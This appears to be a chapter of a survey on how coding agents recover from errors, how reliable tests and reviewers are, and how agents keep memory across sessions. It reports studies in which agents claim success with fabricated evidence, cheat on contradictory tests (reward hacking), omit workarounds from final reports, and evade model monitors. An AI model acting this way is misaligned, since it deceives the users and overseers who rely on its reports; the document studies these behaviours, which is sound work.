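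An agent can sometimes check code without running it. Fu and colleagues cite QualityFlow, a system in which a model simulates the execution line by line and predicts the test results. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, its predictions had precision and recall above 98%. But a model can simulate only what is in its context, and many failures in larger projects depend on installed software, files or settings that it hasn't seen.

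Training affects what a model does with feedback. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to recognize and correct them. The training barely helped, and even when a model recognized its own error, it often repeated it. The artificial errors differed too much from the models' own. Wu and colleagues think this mismatch helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good attempts.

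### A failure that went unseen for twenty steps

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, followed errors through whole runs of coding agents. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and combined seven models with three harnesses. After dropping tasks that some combinations hadn't completed, they had 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels. Two people then independently checked each failed run and settled disagreements by discussion.

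The researchers marked up to three moments in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, led to the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The third moment is the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first sign at about step 16. Half of all failed runs lasted at least 27 steps.

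In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. At step 2, it searched for the repository's `.git` folder and tried to `cd` into the folder containing it. The command printed nothing, and the agent wrongly concluded that the move had worked.

This can happen when the search finds nothing, because a command of this form then reduces to `cd .`, which stays in the current folder and gives no error. By step 6 the agent was working in the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page of the site. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to record its work and got the message "not a git repository". Running `pwd` at step 3 would have shown the problem twenty steps earlier.

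Most decisive errors left the agent little time to recover. The median gap between the error and lock-in, the point after which the agent didn't recover, was one step. The gap was at least three steps in 43.9% of failed runs, and more than ten in 239 of them. A person or a better agent might have rescued some of these runs.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to misuse of available information, 32.8% to lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% to problems in the environment. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused another 14.9%.

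In one Gemini run, an agent asked to create a shared folder tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed because `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent wrongly assumed that it lacked permission to create the folder, so it created one in the wrong place and carefully checked that folder's access rules.

In some of these cases, the information was available only in a loose sense. In the website run, the agent could have found its current folder by running another command, but the answer wasn't in its context. A better model might have thought to check, and a harness that displayed the current folder after every command might have helped the same model.

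### What successful runs do differently

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. The median recovery took 5 steps, while the median unsuccessful recovery attempt in failed runs took 12.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of successful runs. In failed runs, they did so before lock-in only 37% of the time.

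Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on a signal matters more than receiving one, but the figures only partly support this. In many failed runs, the first signal came after lock-in, when a response no longer counted, so some responses were missing because the signal came too late. A harness that exposes errors sooner could therefore help even if the model reacts to them the same way.

After lock-in, few agents stopped. The table shows what they mainly did instead, and how much of the remaining work each behaviour used up.

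| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where it occurred alongside other behaviours. In 84% of those cases it began at lock-in or later, so it was usually a result of the failure and not its cause. This is a serious problem for a programmer who reads only the agent's final message, because the false report tends to come when the work is already beyond repair.

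Agents wasted the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. Each fix may look sensible given the diagnosis, so the agent has no obvious reason to question the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting the length of a repair attempt. A limit seems reasonable as a prompt to reconsider, but a strict one would also cut off some slow repairs that would have worked.

### Do newer models recover better?

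*Failure as a Process* tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. They solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. The percentages may not hold for current models, and studies of later models measure recovery in other ways.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong et al., 2026) examined 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The agents solved 64.2% to 78.4% of the problems, depending on the model and harness. Search loops, in which an agent makes at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test, occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. They were also more common on hard problems, so they may result from the difficulty of the problem rather than cause the failure.

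Unsupported claims of completion were fairly rare. In 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of successful ones, the agent said it had finished even though no check had succeeded since its last edit. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 26%, because Shu and colleagues looked for missing checks, and an unchecked claim can be true, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted false evidence.

Recent models often recover from errors that come with a clear message. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested them on robot-planning tasks in which they controlled the robot by writing code. Opus 5.5 completed 48 of the 105 episodes that contained an execution error, such as malformed code or a command the interface rejected. Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28 such episodes. In one task, Opus 5.5's first two programs failed before the robot moved, but it reached the goal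 in round seven.

Silent errors, which produce no error message, are much harder to correct. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied agents that use tools for tasks such as phone support and managing personal apps. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line receives a message saying that the change succeeded. The researchers saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error of its own, and had 12 models continue from them.

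They also varied how much help the models received. GPT-6.1 Sol, by far the best at correcting errors, ran on 75 of the situations:

| Help given to GPT-6.1 Sol | Errors corrected | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% |

A full recovery meant correcting the error and finishing the task without damaging anything else. In the phone and banking tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. No other model corrected more than 3% of the errors unaided.

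These are low estimates of r. For most of the 129 errors, the researchers either proved that no fix was possible or did not find one. The models also usually had to fix another model's mistakes rather than their own. Still, on phone, banking and similar tasks with a known fix, the best model fully recovered in only 54% of runs, even with a repair plan.

In a set of everyday app tasks, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the final test left the original error in place. Some of these never reversed a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues did not test software repositories, where version history makes many mistakes easier to undo. But an agent can commit a silent error to a repository just as easily, and Git will store it without warning.

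Training agents to recover from errors has limited benefits. *ReTerm* (2026) trained an agent this way on terminal tasks, and it outperformed both the original model and one trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The agent still recovered from no more than 32% of errors in planning, implementation, verification, or time and resource management, though it recovered from tool misuse more often.

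Models also differ in whether they look for errors that nobody has mentioned. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for game development, found that Claude Opus 5 usually searched for further bugs on its own. Opus 4.8 also found extra bugs but sometimes declined to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped once it had dealt with the problems named in its instructions. This may be what the programmer wanted, but it leaves any unreported bugs undiscovered.

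### More testing is not always better

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that used a larger share of their steps for tests and other checks tended to solve more problems, with a correlation of 0.50. Agents that typically made their first edit later, after more reading, also tended to solve more problems, with a stronger correlation of 0.68.

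Better models may do both of these things and also write better code, so the correlations don't prove that extra checking causes success. One agent solved 78% of the problems even though only 0.1% of its steps were checks.

The length of a run is an equally unreliable sign that it is failing. Every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 14% and 112%, but hard problems need more steps and also cause more failures. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same problem, the successful ones took longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. A harness that stopped every unusually long run would therefore stop some that would have succeeded.

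The same difficulty affects a finding in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). When agents wrote their own tests, they ran them an average of 6.45 times per unsolved problem and 4.82 times per solved one. Running the tests almost certainly didn't cause the failures, since a stuck agent has more reason to test again.

On one task in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ran formal tests an average of 12.4 times per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran them 3.4 times. Both succeeded in all five runs. This is a single task, but it shows that an agent can succeed with few tests if the code is right early on.

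Repeating a test is useful only if something has changed or the previous result was unclear. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes had good reasons to repeat a test, such as a wrong test command or output that the harness had cut short. In other cases, the result was already clear and the agent ran the same test again without editing the program, which uses up steps without raising r.

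### When outside intervention helps

Another program can watch the agent and step in when a run goes wrong, but the right time to step in is hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judge whether lock-in had happened. When it raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when it knew just the task's name. Knowing the main requirements raised this to 28.8%. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

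Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, tested a similar idea on real work at Meta. They first examined 42,920 coding-agent runs and found misbehaviour in about 29%. The most common kinds were failing to follow instructions (16% of runs) and repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly (14%). Some runs had more than one kind.

Wink uses a second model to read the run at fixed intervals while the coding agent continues working. If the second model detects a problem, the harness adds a short instruction to the agent's context. In one case, an agent kept failing to run its tests because it had skipped a setup script. Wink added an instruction to run `activate.sh` first, and the tests then worked.

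Of the runs with one intervention, 90.9% recovered, compared with 79.1% of those with several. A run counted as recovered if the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress within the next 15 steps. A model made these judgements, and manual checks of a few dozen found that about 86% of the recoveries it reported were genuine.

The 90.9% is not a measure of Wink's effect, because some agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem. Their randomized tests give a better idea:

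| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that found misbehaviour | 18.61% | 15.14% | −19% |
| Tool calls that failed | 5.29% | 5.07% | −4.2% |
| Tokens per session | – | – | −5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | – | – | −4.2% |

The first row comes from a small separate test, and the others from a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half. All four changes were statistically significant. The savings are worthwhile for a large company, but far smaller than a reader might expect from a 90.9% recovery rate. The trial didn't measure whether the finished code was correct.

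Guidance worked best when the remedy was simple. In a sample of recovered runs, 39% involved breaking out of a loop, and 26% involved a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. The rest needed either an instruction not to overdo the work or the right arguments for a tool. Where guidance failed, the agent had ignored it in 37% of cases and stopped too early in 22%. Faulty tools and difficult merge conflicts, where two sets of changes overlap, accounted for another 30%.

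A better model still needs some such guidance. Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 13.2%, but loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. Both models are now about a year old, and newer models may have different failure rates.

Intervening at every error would also waste time, because agents get past many of them on their own. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop applications. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent worked past the error without visibly recognizing it.

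If coding agents repaired the same share, the formula would give 143 steps instead of 69. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend saving intervention for errors that the agent is unlikely to resolve. They trained a system to predict which errors those are, and it scored 9% better in relative terms than the strongest existing method. The gain is modest, but the problem is hard because the system has to use only the run up to the error, before the agent has had a chance to respond.

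## When the check itself is wrong

A feedback loop brings a system closer to whatever its check measures. A thermostat fixed above a radiator keeps the air around it at 20 degrees, however cold the rest of the room is. Similarly, a coding agent that fixes every test failure ends up with a program that passes the tests but may not do what the user wanted.

In the delivery example, suppose the agent misreads the shop's promise as offering free delivery only on orders above €50. It writes a test that expects a €4.95 charge on an order of exactly €50. The existing code passes, and the agent reports that there is no bug. Running the test again won't help, because the code and the test contain the same mistake.

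### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an agent keeps attempting a task until its tests pass. Write q for the chance that any one attempt is right and f for the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway. If right code always passes, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- It is right and passes, with probability q.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − q)f.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − q)(1 − f), and the agent tries again.

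The agent discards the failures, so the chance that the accepted program is right is the share of passes that are right:

P(right, given a pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

| Chance that one attempt is right (q) | Trust in a pass if f = 0.2 | Trust in a pass if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 69% |

Passing the tests is therefore the weakest evidence of correctness on the hardest tasks. For 90% of passing attempts to be correct, the tests can let through about 17% of wrong attempts when 60% of all attempts are correct (q = 0.6), but only 1.2% when 10% are correct (q = 0.1).

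The formula doesn't include the number of attempts because retrying makes a pass more likely without changing the chance that a passing program is right. At q = 0.1 and f = 0.2, a single attempt has a 10% chance of producing a right program that passes and an 18% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. With up to ten attempts, these figures rise to 34% and 62%.

The formula assumes that right code always passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a more general version in which right code passes with probability τ:

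P(right, given a pass) = τq / (τq + (1 − q)f)

If the tests reject half of all correct programs, the probability that a passing program is correct drops from 36% to 22% at q = 0.1 and f = 0.2. Overly strict tests therefore waste good work and also increase the share of passing programs that are wrong.

It also assumes that attempts are independent and that q is the same for each. But q can vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A coding agent's attempts are also not independent, because it reads the failed test before trying again. This may help it find the bug, which raises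 q, but it may also help it satisfy the test without fixing the program, which raises f.

Experiments with short Python exercises fit the formula. For *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a limited set of tests and ran them on a much larger one. Programs by weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a pass is least reliable.

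### How often tests accept wrong code

Most of the evidence about real projects comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose final tests the agents never see. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches (sets of code changes) from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files the human developers changed for their own fix. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They estimated that about 11% were wrong, including patches with errors that no existing test caught.

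In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model produce plausible but wrong patches, then wrote stronger tests to reject them. The new tests also rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before the program handed it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

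The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. If those tests are correct, 37.8% of its attempts were wrong, and 16.6% of all attempts were wrong but passed the original tests. That gives f = 16.6 / 37.8, or about 0.44, more than twice the value in the earlier example. This figure is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. A model also helped write the stronger tests, and some of them may reject acceptable code.

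Human reviewers apply a wider standard than tests do. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. Even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years before.

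Some of the patches rejected in METR's study broke other code or failed to fix the problem, but others were badly written or ignored the project's style, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their patches after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

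METR found such a rejection in only one of 27 problems, a small and non-random sample. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, which naturally include those with broken tests, so its figure applies to hard problems and would be too high for the benchmark as a whole. But q is also low on these problems, so the assumption that correct code always passes is weakest where a pass is already the least reliable sign of correct code.

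SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, had similar faults, and OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or the test environment. Another 141 had tests for requirements that the instructions never stated, and 34 had tests that missed part of the change.

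Ordinary projects may have worse tests than these benchmarks. Benchmark designers choose tasks that come with tests, and several teams have since checked those tests, whereas many companies have old code with hardly any tests.

### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent can fill some of these gaps by writing tests, but the same model usually writes both the program and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures respond to loads. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In 55%, the agent tested too few situations and relied on general properties that a wrong answer could also have.

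Adding tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to check other agents' solutions. Sixteen of the checkers imposed conditions the task did not justify. For eight of these, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition, so the tests passed without exposing the error.

Running a new test on the old code is a useful safeguard. A test for a bug should fail before the repair and pass after it, as the €50 test did in the six-call example. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), earlier research found that filtering patches through such tests substantially raised the share that were correct. The safeguard rules out tests that pass whatever the code does, but it doesn't show that the test's expected value is the one the user wanted.

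### Passing without doing the task

In the cases so far, the agent made an honest mistake and the tests missed it. An agent can also pass a test it has good reason to think is wrong, or write code that fits the test instead of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs from the fabricated reports of success that often follow a failed run, because the tests do pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by coding agents without judging their intentions. It changes the tests in existing benchmark tasks to contradict the written instructions. The agents are supposed to follow the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on short programming puzzles.

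The rates depended heavily on what the agent could do besides cheat:

| Change to the set-up | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and explain a faulty test, on puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Similar strict instructions, on SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person, on SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% |
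| Several submissions with feedback, on SWE-bench tasks | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |

In the last row, the correction loop itself increased cheating by five percentage points. The same feedback raised apparent success, measured by the pass rate on the ordinary tasks, from 80% to 83%. Being able to ask for help made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the OpenAI models.

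Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat when a test is wrong. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

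The cheating may partly be a reasonable response to conflicting instructions. The agents had to implement the specification, but the researchers also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should report the conflict, no agent cheated in 280 further runs. The agents' reports are harder to excuse. In the runs where GPT-5.6, Qwen or DeepSeek cheated, the model's reasoning included the conflict 95% of the time, but the final report clearly explained it only 27% of the time. About 60% of the reports mentioned the workaround at least in part, but many of those didn't make clear that it broke the specification.

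Claude's cheating rate isn't zero on every set of tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found rates of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on impossible versions of short programming puzzles. These results also count against a conclusion in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested Opus 4.8 and judged that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. That paper's more useful finding is that, across eight models and twenty tasks, more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks.

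Tests can also overstate success even when they are consistent with the instructions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large projects, such as a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature by itself, while the hidden ones checked combinations of features that the specification also required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

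*SpecBench* is too broad in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because an agent that builds two working features but fails to connect them may simply have written a bug. Program size also explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The gap is better treated as a measure of how much passing the visible tests overstates the quality of the work. More effort didn't remove it, and in several settings it grew as the agent kept revising its program against the visible tests.

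### Anthropic's separate evaluator

No test exists for many qualities, such as whether an application is pleasant to use, so a harness may ask the agent to judge its own work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents tended to praise their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar tendency on SWE-bench problems, where models scored their own patches higher for correctness than identical patches attributed to another model.

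An engineer at Anthropic therefore split the work among three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a builder wrote the application, and an evaluator graded it. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on the criteria for counting it as finished, and one stage had 27. The evaluator opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It also checked the database and the interfaces between parts of the program. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults.

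The evaluator was also lenient at first. It tested only the obvious features, and when it found real faults, it dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that differed from a person's, and rewrote its instructions. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

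In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the harness also had the planning agent, and the engineer who tuned the evaluator also judged the results.

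With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator grade the work only at the end. On tasks the newer model could already do reliably, the evaluator added cost but little benefit. This fits the formula, which shows that when q is 0.9, only 2% of passes are wrong even with weak tests. On harder work, the evaluator still found serious gaps. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button captured no sound. But the evaluator couldn't hear, so it was less help in judging the music.

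### What the remedies can and cannot catch

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code that fits only the visible tests | Anything the hidden tests also leave out | Tests the agent can't read |
| Differential testing: running two versions on the same inputs | Differences in behaviour that nobody thought to test for | Mistakes that both versions share | A trusted version, or several independent attempts |
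| A second model | Missing features and faults that have no test | Errors that look plausible to both models | More model calls, and tuning |
| Human review | Poor design, misread requests and faulty tests | Details the reviewer overlooks | Hours of skilled work |

A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 10% of attempts are right (q = 0.1), and each of two checks passes all the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones. With one check, 36% of the attempts that pass are right. If the two checks' mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong attempts pass both, and 74% of the attempts that pass both are right. If the second check passes half of the wrong attempts that the first passed, that share is only 53%.

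Hidden tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Read-only tests restored that feedback and blocked some forms of cheating. Hiding a test doesn't make it more thorough. The SWE-bench Verified tests were hidden, but they passed the 2,184 patches that stronger tests rejected.

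**Differential testing** often flags patches that aren't wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu had a model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the human fix, or the reverse. They found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches, but of the 77 they examined by hand, only 28.6% were certainly wrong. A programmer with a new bug also has no human fix to compare with, but can compare several attempts with each other. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a wrong program that had passed a benchmark's tests until a newly generated input exposed it. Differential testing suits changes that shouldn't alter behaviour, such as tidying up old code, because the old version can serve as the reference.

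A second model reviewing the work can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the task. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 was too lenient in the review test described earlier, accepting most of the wrong work.

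Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of math problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. Repeat reviews by the same model do differ, however. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that they overlapped in only 52.2% of their findings.

Models are also unreliable at detecting cheating in large projects. The models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild whole programs and had nine model judges look for cheating. When the three stronger agents had internet access, the judges flagged 20–36% of the tasks but disagreed with one another on 40–57%.

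**Human review** is the only one of the four that can settle what the user meant, but it is slow. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review 200 suspect tasks, about two hours each. To check a corrected instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and kept the correction only if that engineer's program passed the tests. Few companies could review every change an agent makes this way.

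People also tend to trust the test over the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults that the researchers found in their own tests while building a benchmark. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

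## What agents write down for later sessions, and whether it helps

While repairing a program, an agent may learn that the tests need a running database, or that the obvious fix breaks another page. An agent in a later session has to rediscover this unless someone wrote it down.

Coding agents carry information between sessions in four main forms: context files that people write, notes that the agent writes, searchable stores of past work, and saved procedures. This information often changes what agents do, but the evidence that it helps them finish more tasks is weaker. Notes help most when they contain information the agent couldn't easily have found in the project.

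### Four kinds of memory

| Kind | What triggers a write | What it stores | How it reaches a later session | How it gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | A person sets up a project or tires of repeating a correction | Commands, conventions, folder layout, prohibitions | The harness loads it at the start | A person edits it, or an agent does so while changing the code |
| Agent's notes | A user's correction, the model's own choice, or a background job | Short facts and preferences | The harness loads the notes, or an index to them | The agent or user edits them, or a rule drops unused ones |
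| Searchable store | The end of a session, a new commit, or a command from the agent | Transcripts, diagnoses, failed attempts, decisions | The agent or harness searches it and adds the best matches to the context | Software re-indexes changed files, but old diagnoses often stay until someone removes them |
| Saved procedure | Someone writes up a task that keeps recurring | Steps, sometimes with scripts | The model sees a short description and loads the rest if it seems relevant | Whoever maintains it edits the steps |

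These kinds overlap. Many harnesses have a command that makes the agent draft the context file, and some agents add their own notes to a file that people also edit.

Saved procedures are usually called skills. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes the format, which Anthropic introduced and then published as an open specification. A skill for releasing a new version might tell the agent to update the change log, run the full test suite and label the commit. Loading only the description at first saves space, but the model then has to recognize from that description that it needs the skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that a skill takes effect only if the agent invokes it and follows its instructions.

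Most skills seem to add little. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compared runs with and without a skill in 3,920 pairs. The few skills that helped gave the agent steps it would otherwise have left out, and they raised success by up to 17.7 percentage points.

### What existing agents keep

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. It excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it only in compiled form.

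Five of the 13 agents carried no learned knowledge from one session to the next. Four of these exist mainly to run benchmarks, where each task is separate. The fifth, OpenHands, is also popular for everyday programming. It loads instructions that people have written for a project but never adds to them. A sixth, Agentless, saves intermediate results so it can resume an interrupted run, but it learns nothing from one task that it could use in another.

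The others differ mostly in who decides what to keep:

- **Aider** loads settings that the user has written.
- **Cline** and **Gemini CLI** give the model a tool for saving instructions. Gemini CLI's tool adds them to `GEMINI.md`, under a heading that marks them as the agent's additions.
- **Codex** uses a background process. A small model extracts memories from recent sessions, and a larger one merges them. The process ranks memories by how often the agent uses them and removes stale ones.
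- **OpenCode** saves the whole session in a database, including tool output and costs, so that the user can resume it.
- **Prometheus** combines a memory service, a map of the code and saved checkpoints.

A model that chooses its own notes doesn't know what a later session will need, and a model writing a summary for compaction has the same problem. A background process can look at several sessions together, but it may store a mistaken conclusion that no person has seen. Ranking notes by how often agents use them doesn't fix such mistakes, because an agent may use a wrong note as often as a right one.

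*Harness Engineering* (2026), a later study of eleven agents, found that Gemini CLI now also has a private memory index for each project. Some harnesses load a subfolder's context file only when the agent opens a file in that subfolder, which keeps irrelevant instructions out of the context.

### One note from discovery to decay

Suppose an agent working on the online shop runs `pytest`, a common command for Python tests. Forty tests fail because no database is running. The agent searches the project's settings and finds that the team uses `make test`, which starts a database first. The detour takes six tool calls. The agent then saves one line: "Run tests with `make test`; plain `pytest` fails without the database."

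A week later, the same model loads the note in a new session and runs the right command on the first try, avoiding the extra steps it took in the first session.

Two months later, the team switches to a different command and deletes the old one. The note is now wrong, but in the next session the agent gets an error message, looks for the new command and can correct the note.

It would be worse if the team kept the old command but put its new tests in a folder that command doesn't cover. `make test` would still pass, but it would check only part of the program. The stale note would raise f, the chance that wrong code passes the tests, without producing any error.

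Whether a note is worth keeping depends on how often it is wrong. Let u be the chance that a session uses it, and w the share of those uses in which it is out of date. If a correct note saves s tokens, a wrong one wastes h, and carrying the note costs c in every session, it pays for itself when

u × ((1 − w)s − wh) > c

or, rearranged,

w < (s − c/u) / (s + h)

Suppose half of all sessions use the note (u = 0.5), a correct note saves 5,000 tokens, a wrong one wastes 40,000 (h = 40,000), and carrying it uses 200. The note is then worthwhile only if it is wrong less than about 10% of the time. These figures are invented, and the formula includes only tokens. If a wrong note lets a serious bug reach customers, h could be far larger.

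### Do context files help?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study led from ETH Zurich. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had no context files, so each agent generated its own. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written such files. Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.5, Qwen Code on a small Qwen model, and Codex on GPT-5.2 in one set of runs and GPT-5.1 mini in another.

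| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in share solved | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| The agent | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| The project's developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | +19% |

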